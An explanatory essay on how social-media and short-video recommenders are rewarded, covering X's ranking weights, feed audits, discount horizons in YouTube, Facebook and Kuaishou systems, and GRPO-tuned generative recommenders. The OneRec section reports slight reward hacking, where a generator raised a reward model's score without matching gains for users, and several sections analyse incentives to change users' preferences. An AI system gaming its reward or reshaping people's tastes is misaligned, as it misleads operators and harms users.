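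In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will view a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have compared with likes and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that it is also unclear whether all users have them yet. Better predictions of viewing time leave the reward formula unchanged but make the system more effective at raising the reward, while training retrieval on finished posts gives an earlier stage a new target. With the announcement, Musk shared a chart of "user active seconds" per day, which he said was reaching new highs almost every day. If X uses that number to decide which versions to keep, it is a launch metric and could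 matter more than any weight in the table.

The reward also depends on what the company records. In November 2026 Musk said that X had been counting time spent on videos twice on iPhones, and apologised for the poor videos that had flooded people's feeds. He didn't say how long this had gone on. Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste* gives the example of a four-second pause that the app logs as eight. A model trained on such a log will overestimate how long people watch videos, and the ranking will favour videos as a result. The system was therefore rewarding the logging error as well as the attention its designers had intended to reward.

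Even complete weights would leave most of the feed's behaviour unexplained. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The predictions also come from data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued, about the 2023 release, that data matters much more than code, because two models trained on the same data behave more alike than two copies of one algorithm trained on different data. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes a related complaint about the new system, that preferences once visible in the code are now built into the trained model. Both are right about what decides which posts appear, but the weights are no less useful for identifying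 the reward, because they show what the predictions are for.

### Inferring the reward from outside

Most platforms don't publish their weights, so outsiders have to work backwards from what people see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this for X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. The participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance. They also installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen, and their algorithmic For You feed. An AI model then rated the values that each post expressed.

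Posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes how the researchers examined participants' activity over 24 hours to find out why. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, and often replied to posts that did not, frequently to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein told 404 Media there was some evidence that the algorithm learned more from them than from other interactions.

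The published weights make this plausible. If the other 93.2% of interactions had all been likes, replies would have made up about two thirds of the total score under the 2023 weights. But nobody outside X knows whether those weights still applied in the autumn of 2024. Bier's later admission about the reply predictor is better evidence, because he could see the system.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account, reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with, but the details support this only for replies, which were a small minority of responses. Likes and reposts were more common on posts people agreed with. Replies therefore point away from people's values, which matters a great deal if a platform weights replies heavily, but very little if it doesn't.

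*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, compared feeds in a similar way. It collected tweets from users' algorithmic timelines and from the chronological timelines they would otherwise have had, and asked the users about them. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and these left readers feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Because each person saw tweets from both timelines, differences between people cannot explain these results. The audit shows that Twitter was rewarding a poor stand-in for what users said they wanted from political tweets, but it does not show which part of the score was responsible.

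That limit applies to all work of this kind, because many different rewards would produce the same feed. An outsider can recover only the ratios between weights, and cannot recover even those when responses occur together. If the posts that draw angry replies also keep people reading for longer, a reward for replies and a reward for reading time will favour much the same posts. Epstein and colleagues randomised neither the weights nor their participants' behaviour, so people could also have argued more because the feed showed them more to argue with. The researchers believe that the feed and people's behaviour influence each other in a loop. The gap was wider for Democrats, and Epstein says he doesn't know whether this is because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more to posts they dislike.

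An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could set up test accounts with identical histories, have half of them reply to certain posts and the other half only linger on the same posts, and then compare the two groups' feeds to see which behaviour changes the feed more. This would not isolate the reply weight, because a reply also changes the model's predictions about the user. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, which randomised the type of feed to see how it affected people's opinions.

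### Asking users what they want

A platform can also include people's stated preferences in the reward. Shirali's listener would say in a survey that she wants calm music while working, even though she keeps clicking on the singer. X's "not interested" button already collects stated preferences, though only from people who press it.

Meta asks more systematically, by showing some users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, a question about the video they have just watched. The people who answer aren't typical users, so Meta weights their responses. If heavy users are twice as likely to answer as light users, for instance, each of their answers should count half as much. A survey covers only a small share of viewings, so a platform that wants to use it for ranking has to train a model to predict the answer for the rest. The platform can then include the predicted answer in the score with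 a weight, as it does with a predicted like.

According to Social Media Today, Meta says that its recommendations achieved only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. The article does not explain what this is a percentage of. It could be the share of recommended videos that viewers said they were interested in, which would be a large improvement in the feed. It could also be how often a model correctly predicts the survey answer, which would measure the model's accuracy but reveal little about what people ended up watching. Meta also says that the better recommendations encourage "repeat visits". A company can put survey answers in its ranking score and still judge the result by whether people come back. If it does, it will keep the survey term only as long as the term helps bring them back.

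In October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could tell the feed in their own words what they wanted more or less of, and that recommendations would respond within the same session. Users can also add and manage topics on a page called "Your algorithm". These requests may change the reward, or they may only be part of the state, as further evidence about what the user will watch. Suppose a woman asks for less celebrity gossip but watches it whenever it appears. If her request changes the reward, gossip should stay low in her feed. If the request is only part of the state, her viewing will gradually outweigh it. Meta says that it combines the text with everything it already understands about what the user enjoys, which fits the second possibility better but does not establish it. Any user could test this on their own account over time.

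Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested a system in which users do set the reward. People chose how much weight to give to different values, and the system ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could use the controls to build feeds that matched their values, and these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. One worry is that people will build echo chambers, which Epstein called "a very scary and dark reality". Milli and colleagues saw signs of this when they re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The new ranking had less anger and hostility but tended to favour the user's own political side.

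Using survey answers as the reward does not remove the possible incentive to change users either. A survey records what a person wants when she answers. If a month of conspiracy videos has given her a taste for more, she can truthfully say she is interested, and a system that optimised a month ahead would gain from having given her that taste. Survey answers are probably harder to raise by accident than clicks, because a person has to endorse what she saw. But whatever the reward, whether the system gains from changing her depends on how far ahead it optimises.

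### Documenting the choice

X's weights changed several times between August and December 2026, so a description of its reward goes out of date within weeks. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a running document of what a system optimises and why. In it, they record the intended goal, the reward that stands in for it, their assumptions about how users will respond, and how they will check for unwanted effects. They update the document whenever they change the system or learn that an assumption was wrong. The paper includes a sample report for MovieLens, a film recommender.

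X's repository provides part of a Reward Report for the mutual-follow bonus, a change that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes as documented from end to end. A full report would also include the evidence that angry replies were distorting the feed, X's definition of ragebait, and the measurements behind Bier's claim that the bonus reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. It would also name the launch metric and record how user active seconds changed when ragebait declined.

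## Finding how far ahead the system optimises

Suppose a feed can show a man either varied content or topic X. Varied content gets 0.5 clicks per step on average and doesn't change his preferences. Topic X gets only 0.3, but each time he sees it, he becomes a permanent fan with probability p. Once he is a fan, X gets 0.7.

Showing him X costs the feed 0.2 clicks now. If he becomes a fan, the feed gains 0.2 clicks on every later step, because it can show him X at 0.7 instead of varied content at 0.5. With a discount factor of γ, these later gains are worth

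0.2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.2γ/(1 − γ)

The feed gets them with probability p, so showing X pays only if

p · 0.2γ/(1 − γ) > 0.2, which simplifies to γ > 1/(1 + p)

If the attempt fails, the man is unchanged, so the calculation is the same as before. A feed that gains from trying once therefore gains from trying until it works. It gains when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds 1 + 1/p steps.

| Chance that X makes him a fan | γ must exceed | Effective horizon must exceed |
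|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 11 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 101 steps |

At γ = 0.99, with a horizon of 100 steps, pushing X is worthwhile for the feed if the chance is one in ten, but not quite worthwhile if it is one in a hundred. A myopic feed never gains from pushing X. The reward is the same in all these cases, so knowing that a feed maximises clicks isn't enough to tell whether it has an incentive to change people.

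Some systems add up rewards over a fixed window instead of discounting them. The same threshold applies, so a window of N steps, including the present one, must be longer than 1 + 1/p.

How far ahead a system optimises depends as much on the length of its steps as on its discount factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that ranks new products with a discount factor of 0.5, and a system at Meta that bids in advertising auctions with one of 0.9998. Meta's much higher discount factor gives an effective horizon of only about three and a half days, compared with two days for Taobao, because Meta's steps are minutes and Taobao's are days.

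### The next click

A feed that ranks stories by predicted clicks has γ = 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) says that practical recommenders were largely of this kind, and that YouTube's homepage ranker scored videos by predicted immediate engagement. Engineers can also optimise a day ahead without reinforcement learning, by training a model to predict whether a reader will open the app tomorrow and ranking stories by that prediction.

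*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents a contextual bandit designed to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The algorithm uses a list of features describing the current visitor and the available articles, in place of a state that changes over time. It estimates each article's click rate, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and shows the article with the highest total. Suppose it estimates a click rate of 5% for a football story, give or take half a percentage point, and 4% for a new film review, give or take two points. It shows the review, because the review's click rate could be as high as 6%, compared with 5.5% for the football story.

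The bandit that Li and colleagues describe gives up some clicks now to learn which articles people like, so that it can get more clicks later. This serves the stated goal of maximising clicks "in the long run". Like any contextual bandit, it has no incentive to change people's tastes, for example by turning them into fans of film reviews.

The bandit got 12.5% more clicks than one that ignored the features of visitors and articles. Li and colleagues measured this offline, using a log of over 33 million events in which Yahoo had chosen the articles at random. They counted only the events where their algorithm would have made the same choice. This method is reliable if each visit is independent of earlier ones. It can't detect any lasting effect of the algorithm on readers, because nobody in the log had ever used the algorithm.

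### The next few hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The recommender was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the videos they suggested. For each logged recommendation, REINFORCE adds up the rewards that followed and makes the recommendation more likely in that situation by an amount that grows with the total.

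The reward combined several user activities and was zero for a video the user didn't click. The total reward covered 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues include a discount factor in their equations but don't give its value. The state was a list of numbers in which a recurrent neural network summarised the user's past activity, along with details such as the device and time of day.

If a viewer watches one video every ten minutes for an hour, at most six steps fall within the window. Pushing topic X would then be worthwhile only if each attempt had a better than one in five chance of making the viewer a fan. For someone who watches at the same rate for ten hours, a chance of about one in sixty would be enough. A change that shows up only next week adds nothing to either viewer's total.

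REINFORCE is designed to learn from choices made by the policy it is training, but many of the choices in YouTube's logs came from older versions of the policy or from other recommenders. Without a correction, the new policy would tend to copy those choices. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards between 1 and 10 and an old policy that favoured the items with the lowest rewards. By their formula, an uncorrected learner would eventually choose the best item less than 5% of the time.

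The off-policy correction multiplies each example by

π(a | s)/β(a | s)

where π is the new policy's probability of recommending video a to a user in state s, and β is an estimate of the old recommenders' probability of doing so. If the new policy is twice as likely to recommend a video as the old ones were, the example counts double. Chen and colleagues capped the ratio at about 20, so that a few lucky clicks on rarely shown videos would not dominate the training.

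A further correction accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. It multiplies the update for a video by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos drawn from the policy and π is the video's probability on each draw. With K = 16, the factor is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never recommends. It falls below 0.1 once π reaches 30%, because the video is then almost certain to be on the list. Training therefore adds probability to other good videos instead of making a favourite even more likely.

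The off-policy ratio corrects for the recommendation itself but not for the ones that followed it, which limits what the system can learn about changing users. Suppose the old recommenders always returned to varied content after showing X once. A new fan of X would never have had the chance to click on more of it, so the log would not show the gain from creating that fan, however long the window. The full correction also multiplies in the ratios for all the later recommendations, but that product is very unstable. For example, ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) develops a version that includes the ratios for several steps.

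Chen and colleagues tested their changes one at a time in live experiments on YouTube. Adding data from a small group of users who received partly random recommendations raised watch time by 0.07%. The off-policy correction had no significant effect on watch time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. The correction for showing many videos raised watch time by 0.85%, or about 30 seconds for someone who watches an hour a day, but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. Chen and colleagues interpret the earlier rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but they also count the correction for showing many videos as an improvement, although it reduced the number viewed.

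None of these experiments tested whether optimising hours ahead helped, because both groups in each experiment had the same reward function, a criticism Rawat makes in detail. Chen and colleagues never varied the discount factor, and their simulations had no user state that a recommendation could change. The gains also can't be added together, because each improved version became the control for the next experiment. No experiment used the supervised recommender that YouTube might otherwise have used as its control. The results are good evidence that the corrections help, but they provide almost no evidence for the value of planning.

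Gains below 1% can still matter to a platform of this size. *KuaiFormer* (2024) treats a rise of about 0.1% in watch time as significant at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users. In a one-week test on 10% of users, a new transformer-based retrieval model raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41%. A better model of what people like can therefore produce gains about as large as YouTube's, so the size of YouTube's gains isn't evidence that its system was planning.

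### The next few days

Ie and colleagues came much closer to testing the horizon on live users. In YouTube's homepage ranker, they replaced the estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over the following days. The network structure and input features stayed the same. The state was the user's history and past responses, plus fixed attributes.

Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of each video separately and then combines the estimates into the value of a whole page, or slate:

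Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks video i from slate A, and Q(s, i) is the engagement expected from then on if she does. Combining these avoids learning a separate value for every possible page. It relies on the assumption that she picks at most one video and that the others have no effect on her.

Under this assumption, SlateQ would give the scandal headline in the news example no credit for making a reader follow the affair if she didn't click on it. Chen and colleagues also assumed that videos people don't click leave their state unchanged, because people are unlikely to notice them. Both systems could therefore learn to change users only through what they watched.

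The live system used a form of SlateQ based on SARSA, which values the next visit by what the system actually showed on that visit. For each clicked video, the training target was the immediate engagement plus the value of the next homepage visit, discounted by the time between visits. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, for example, engagement three days later would count for 73% as much as engagement now, however many visits were in between. Ie and colleagues capped the period at N days, but they don't disclose N or the discount factor.

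For three weeks, a small fraction of users received the far-sighted ranking while a control group kept the existing one. Engagement was consistently and significantly higher in the far-sighted group, though Ie and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart. Because the two rankers had the same features and network structure, the difference is good evidence that a longer horizon increased engagement.

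A longer horizon rewards anything that raises later engagement, including treating people well, so a gain from one is not evidence that the system changed what people wanted. In a simulation by the same team, far-sighted policies did better mainly by recommending higher-quality items, which made sessions longer. The version later tested on YouTube's homepage earned 1.3% more per session than the myopic one. That gain could also have come from better videos, or from videos that led naturally to others, as Zelazny's novels led Mitos customers to books on mythology.

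### Notifications that pay off later

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's reinforcement learning platform and its use for push notifications. Facebook had been filtering notifications by a weighted sum of predicted responses. Gauci and colleagues argue that this missed a notification's long-term value and the difference that sending it made. For example, someone who opens Facebook every morning may well tap a notification sent then, but she would have opened the app anyway.

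The new policy used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each possible action. The actions were to send the notification or drop it. The state consisted of features of the person and the notification. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The policy sent a notification only if the estimated total for sending it exceeded the total for dropping it by a large enough margin. For the woman who opens the app every morning, the two totals would be close, even if she was very likely to tap.

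In an A/B test, the new policy started level with the old one and then overtook it as Facebook retrained it each day on its own data. An automatic control kept the rate of sending close to the old system's, so the gain probably didn't come from sending more notifications. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but don't state its size or the discount factor. For a similar system that notified the administrators of Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks. That system could therefore have learned about effects over weeks, but the length of the data doesn't show how heavily it weighted them.

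Facebook's platform had a tool that could help answer Flodorner's question of whether a bandit would have done as well. The tool trained a model to predict the next state and the reward, and checked whether any feature of the state both responded to actions and predicted reward. If none did, a bandit would be enough. Gauci and colleagues don't report the result for notifications. Even if the tool found such a feature, notifications might only have changed how recently someone had visited, which is not a preference.

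### The next twenty sessions

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou whose explicit goal is to get users to return. The system learns to minimise the time between sessions. It also receives immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, because a signal that arrives only hours or days later is hard to learn from.

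Separate models predict eight responses to each video, such as watch time and likes. At every request, the policy's action is to choose a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. On X, the weights are the best public evidence of the reward, but at Kuaishou they are the agent's actions, so an outsider who saw only the weights would not see the reward that shaped them.

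The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on their past behaviour, the videos and responses from the last three requests, and features of the candidate videos. The discount factor is 1 between requests in the same session and 0.95 between sessions, so the effective horizon is 20 sessions, or five days for someone who opens the app four times a day. If each step in the topic X example were a session, a horizon of 20 would make X worth pushing whenever it had more than about a 5% chance of creating a fan.

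Cai and colleagues divided Kuaishou users at random between the new system and the cross-entropy method, an automatic search for good ranking weights. After 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, or about eight extra times a year for someone who opens it five times a day. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The two systems differed in much more than their horizons, so the experiment doesn't show how much the horizon contributed.

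Cai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using a simulator built from logged data. They trained a simplified version of the system with discount factors of 0 and 0.9 between sessions. Users returned after an average of 2.00 days at 0 and 1.96 days at 0.9, a difference of about an hour. The full system reached 1.89 days, so its other improvements mattered more than the longer horizon. Even the version with a discount factor of 0 wasn't myopic in the usual sense, because its reward was the time until the user's next visit.

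In the live test, the gap in app openings grew for most of the 100 days. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that training was working. It could also mean that people were gradually forming a stronger habit, and both explanations could be true. The system has a direct incentive to change users' behaviour, because it is rewarded when they open the app sooner. The reward is the same whether people come back out of satisfaction or habit, though Cai and colleagues regard retention as a sign of satisfaction.

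### Whether these systems still run

The papers are evidence of what the companies ran when the papers were written. Chen and colleagues describe their recommender as running in production at YouTube. *Δ-OPE* (2024) cites two follow-up papers with Chen as first author, from 2021 and 2022, so the research continued until at least 2022. Ie and colleagues report a three-week experiment but don't say that YouTube adopted SlateQ afterwards. Facebook had replaced its supervised system for certain types of notification by the time Gauci and colleagues wrote.

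Cai and colleagues said in 2023 that their system had long been fully launched in the Kuaishou app. Kuaishou has since introduced OneRec, a generative recommender, so the 2023 design may no longer control the main feed. None of these papers can show what YouTube, Facebook or Kuaishou runs in 2026.

### Reading the horizon from a paper or code

The training target, the number that the model learns to predict or raise, is the most useful thing to find. In an ordinary click predictor, it is the response to the item shown. In Chen and colleagues' recommender, it includes the rewards from the following hours. In SlateQ, it includes an estimate of the next visit's value, which comes from a second copy of the network that the engineers update less often. If a codebase contains this second copy, or multiplies γ by the value of a next state, the system probably optimises beyond the present response.

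The format of the training data can also indicate how far ahead a system optimises. Facebook's platform joins each decision to the next state, the next action and the time between them. A table with only a user, an item and a click can't be used to train a system this way. But how the company defines its labels also matters, since a single column for "returned within seven days" gives a supervised model a horizon of a week.

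If a paper gives a discount factor, the analyst also needs to know what counts as a step and where the sum of rewards stops. Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 would mean a far shorter horizon if it applied to each request. The analyst also needs to know who or what the sum follows over time. Taobao's system sums rewards over the early life of a product, so its two-day horizon rewards it for promoting a new product now to increase later sales, but the sum has no term for what happens to a particular shopper.

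Some features can be mistaken for signs of a long horizon. A recurrent network or transformer that reads a user's history, such as X's transformer, uses the past to predict the next response, which doesn't show how far ahead the system optimises. Ratios like π/β appear in bandits as well as in full reinforcement learning. The phrase "long-term" may refer to learning about articles, as it does for Li and colleagues, or to a metric the company checks after training.

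The best evidence is an experiment that changes only the horizon. The SlateQ test comes close to this on live users, and Cai and colleagues did it in a simulator. Without such an experiment, a disclosed discount factor shows what the training was meant to increase, but the system may have learned nothing that a myopic one would not. Even if the factor is undisclosed, we can still put some bounds on the horizon. For example, Chen and colleagues' recommender can't have been trained on rewards more than ten hours away, whatever the value of γ.

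## Reading the training method of generative recommenders

A generative recommender produces an item's identifier one token at a time, as a language model produces a sentence. Companies such as Kuaishou and the Chinese shopping site JD.com then tune these models with reinforcement learning, so the training claim holds for them. Whether the models also learn to plan ahead depends on where an episode ends in training. In both companies' best-documented systems, it ends once the model has produced a single item, so these systems aren't trained to plan ahead like the 2023 Kuaishou system, which has a horizon of 20 sessions.

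The identifier is a short code called a semantic ID. OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, uses three tokens for each video. To assign them, Kuaishou groups similar videos into clusters, then clusters them twice more, each time by the differences that the previous round left over. The first token might stand for cooking, for example, and the first two together for noodle dishes. With 8,192 values for each token, there are about 550 billion possible codes. Most match no video, so the model can easily produce an invalid code.

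### Training OneRec

In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), training starts with pretraining, which is ordinary supervised learning. The model receives a user's details and viewing history and learns to predict the three tokens of a video that Kuaishou later showed her. The older recommender had chosen those videos, so a model with only this training could do little more than imitate it.

To go further, Kuaishou needs a reward, so it trains a second network that takes a user and a video and returns one number, the P-Score (short for preference score). This network learns from records of users' responses, such as clicks, likes and long watches, with a weight for each type of response. It can combine predicted responses differently for different people, whereas X adds them up with largely the same weights for everyone.

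Kuaishou then tunes the generator on live data. For a random 1% of users, the generator produces 512 videos each, and the P-Score network rates them. Each video's advantage is its score relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a group has only four videos, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the last video more likely for this user and the others less likely. This is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers use to tune language models. Kuaishou's version limits how much a low-scoring video can change the model, because large changes made training unstable.

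Lowering the probability of videos also concentrated probability on the token that was already most likely and left many valid tokens as unlikely as invalid ones, until more than half of the generated codes matched no video. Kuaishou added a format reward, which reinforces the valid codes among five picked at random from 128 generated ones. This raised the valid share to 95%. When Kuaishou instead checked the five most probable codes, those five were soon always valid, but the valid share of the rest rose and then fell.

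A further adjustment multiplies the P-Score of viral clips from content farms by a factor below 1 whenever the clips exceed a target share. This cut their exposure by 9.59% without a noticeable loss of watch time. The reward therefore includes the company's corrections to the P-Score, just as X's included discounts for strangers and repeated authors.

Kuaishou tested two versions of OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. In one version, a reward model selected among the generator's candidates, and time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in Lite. The other version used the tuned generator alone. Its gains were 0.01% and 0.06%, below the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as significant, and likes fell by at least 2% in both apps. The headline gains thus depended on the selection step, which does the same job as the ranking stage of an ordinary feed. Reinforcement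 learning did contribute, since in a separate comparison tuning on the P-Score raised time spent by 0.26% and 0.22% over the same model without that tuning. It is also impressive that a single model could match Kuaishou's whole pipeline.

### Two kinds of episode

A generative recommender can be modelled as either of two decision processes. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on generating text for search and recommendation, describes the token-level process. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction in Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2025) describes the user-level process, the one used for the news app.

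| | Token level | User level |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user's history and the tokens so far | The user's current situation |
| Action | The next token | The items shown |
| Transition | The token joins the sequence, with certainty | The user may change, with some probability |
| Return | The reward for the finished output | Rewards from this recommendation and later ones |

OneRec's policy update uses the token-level process. Its objective averages over users and generated videos. Each video's reward depends only on that video and the user's current state, and the formula does not include her state afterwards.

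The man in the earlier example gives varied content 0.5 clicks and topic X only 0.3, but he may become a fan of X if he sees it. If the P-Score matched those click rates, X would score below varied content, and the update would make X less likely. This would happen even if one showing were certain to make him a fan, because his later clicks on X would belong to other episodes. So although the training claim holds for OneRec, the incentive claim does not follow from it.

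*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses the token-level case with γ = 1. Over three tokens, this means only that the first token gets as much credit for the video as the last. An analyst could mistake it for an unlimited horizon, which is what γ = 1 would mean in a user-level process without a fixed end. GRPO also has no value function, so it doesn't estimate the value of the next state.

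The end of the episode determines the horizon only if the reward concerns the current video. For the P-Score, the *OneRec Technical Report* lists responses to that video, such as clicks, views and likes, but the list is open-ended. Adding a label for whether the user returns within a week would lengthen the horizon, as it does in a supervised model, even though the episode would still end after three tokens.

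The supervised part of the tuning may also optimise over a longer horizon than the reinforcement learning. Alongside the policy update, Kuaishou keeps training the model to predict the videos it showed, after discarding the half of sessions with the shortest play time. The report doesn't define a session, but if a session contains several videos, one that keeps people watching afterwards is more likely to stay in the training data, and the model learns to recommend it more often. The filtering would then create a weak incentive to affect users for the rest of the session.

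### Optimising a model of the user

In training, OneRec generates 512 videos for a user, and the P-Score network scores them without anyone watching them. The network's score for a video doesn't depend on which videos it has already scored, so a conspiracy video does not change the score of the next one. The generator therefore can't gain reward by changing the user during an update, but it can gain a lot from the network's errors. If the network overrates videos with bright covers, tuning will favour bright covers whether or not people like them.

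In one Kuaishou experiment, the reward was a model's estimate of how likely people were to view a video. Letting the generator learn from its own latest outputs raised this estimate by 5.6%, but time spent in the app only rose from 1.51% to 1.56% above the old system's level. Kuaishou's report attributes the gap to slight "reward hacking", which means raising the reward without achieving what it stands for.

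JD.com's system shows how different safeguards affect this problem. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommends one product per episode, again with three tokens for each item. The reward is a predicted preference between 0 and 1, but a gate sets it to zero if the item's relevance is too low. The full method, GRPO-SR, adds a supervised term that keeps the model close to what people clicked or bought.

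Zou and colleagues measured the "hallucination rate", the share of generated codes that match no product. They also measured the hit rate, here meaning how often 50 generated items included the product the person went on to choose.

| Training | Hit rate | Codes that match no product |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 4.96% |
| GRPO with the gate | 72.5% | 6.03% |
| GRPO-SR with the gate | 74.4% | 2.68% |
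| GRPO without the gate | 69.8% | 1.75% |
| GRPO-SR without the gate | 70.2% | 1.96% |

The supervised term, not the gate, reduced the share of invalid codes. GRPO raised that share even with the gate in place, and adding the supervised term brought it down. Removing the gate lowered it further, but the hit rate then fell below that of the supervised model. The gate keeps recommendations relevant, because without it the model could be rewarded for real products that had little to do with the user.

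In a month-long live test, the supervised version of GenRec got 8.5% more clicks than JD's existing pipeline, and the version with reinforcement learning got 9.5% more. The supervised version, which was trained without a reward, therefore achieved most of the improvement. JD has fully deployed the version with reinforcement learning.

A second JD paper shows more clearly the gap between the reward model's predictions and users' behaviour. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the click predictor from a production ranker as their reward model and combined GRPO with a supervised term in fixed proportions. The predicted click score for the top ten items rose by about 21%, but in a live test, page views, click-through and time spent did not change significantly. The only significant gains were small increases in the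 number of product categories that people saw and clicked on.

To find out why, Xu and colleagues took products that people had chosen and checked where each ranked among 50 candidates. Reordering the candidates by the reward model moved the chosen product up by only half a place on average. With 128 candidates, it moved down slightly. They attribute this to the click logs, which contain responses only to products that people were shown. The reward model is therefore least reliable on products that the old system rarely displayed, and a generator can easily propose many such products.

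The reward model looked much more useful where the generator had ranked the chosen product outside its top third, moving the product up by 11 places out of 50. Part of that gain comes from selection, because even a random order would raise products picked for their low rank, here by nearly five places. Xu and colleagues then narrowed the cases to those where the reward model ranked the chosen product in its top third and products generated for other people near the bottom. The gain grew to 23 places, but this criterion guarantees a gain.

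Their method, AdaGRPO, applies the reward only in those cases and uses supervised learning everywhere else. In its own live test, it raised page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both significant. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so we can't tell from them how much better AdaGRPO is than the fixed mixture. But they show that a higher reward score is poor evidence of any effect on people, wanted or unwanted.

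Some research tunes the recommender without real users. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, train on Amazon reviews with a frozen scoring model. The scoring model ranks 32 candidates. The top five always get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, even if the person would have ignored all 32. With one of the two base models, the hit rate of standard GRPO collapsed on all three Amazon datasets and did not recover. User reactions can't have caused this, because the data contained no reactions to the recommendations. Zheng and colleagues trace the collapse to updates that push some low-scoring items down without limit.

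A reward model can also steer a generator without retraining it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, do this for live streams at Kuaishou. At each step, they rank the possible next tokens by

log P(j) + R(j)/β

where P(j) is the generator's probability for token j and R(j) is the log-odds of the response the reward model predicts. The constant β sets how closely the result stays to the generator. Suppose the generator gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, while the reward model predicts a click with probability 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. At β = 1 the second token ranks higher, and at β = 3 the first does.

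This rule gives the exact solution to a common reinforcement learning objective: maximising expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model. Yang and colleagues calculate this solution, so their steering has the same aim as reinforcement learning but requires no policy training. In a two-week live test with predicted clicks as the reward, click-through rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The reward covered the response to a single stream, so the method took no more account of long-term effects than OneRec's update did.

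### Training on longer trajectories

Papers on generative recommenders often report that more users came back, but this alone doesn't show that the model was trained with a long horizon. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.19% more users retained after seven days, but the part of the model tuned with reinforcement learning had a reward based on watch time relative to the user's own history. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on Taobao's homepage. Seven-day retention rose by 3.73%, but the reward came from click-through. In both cases, the company measured retention afterwards.

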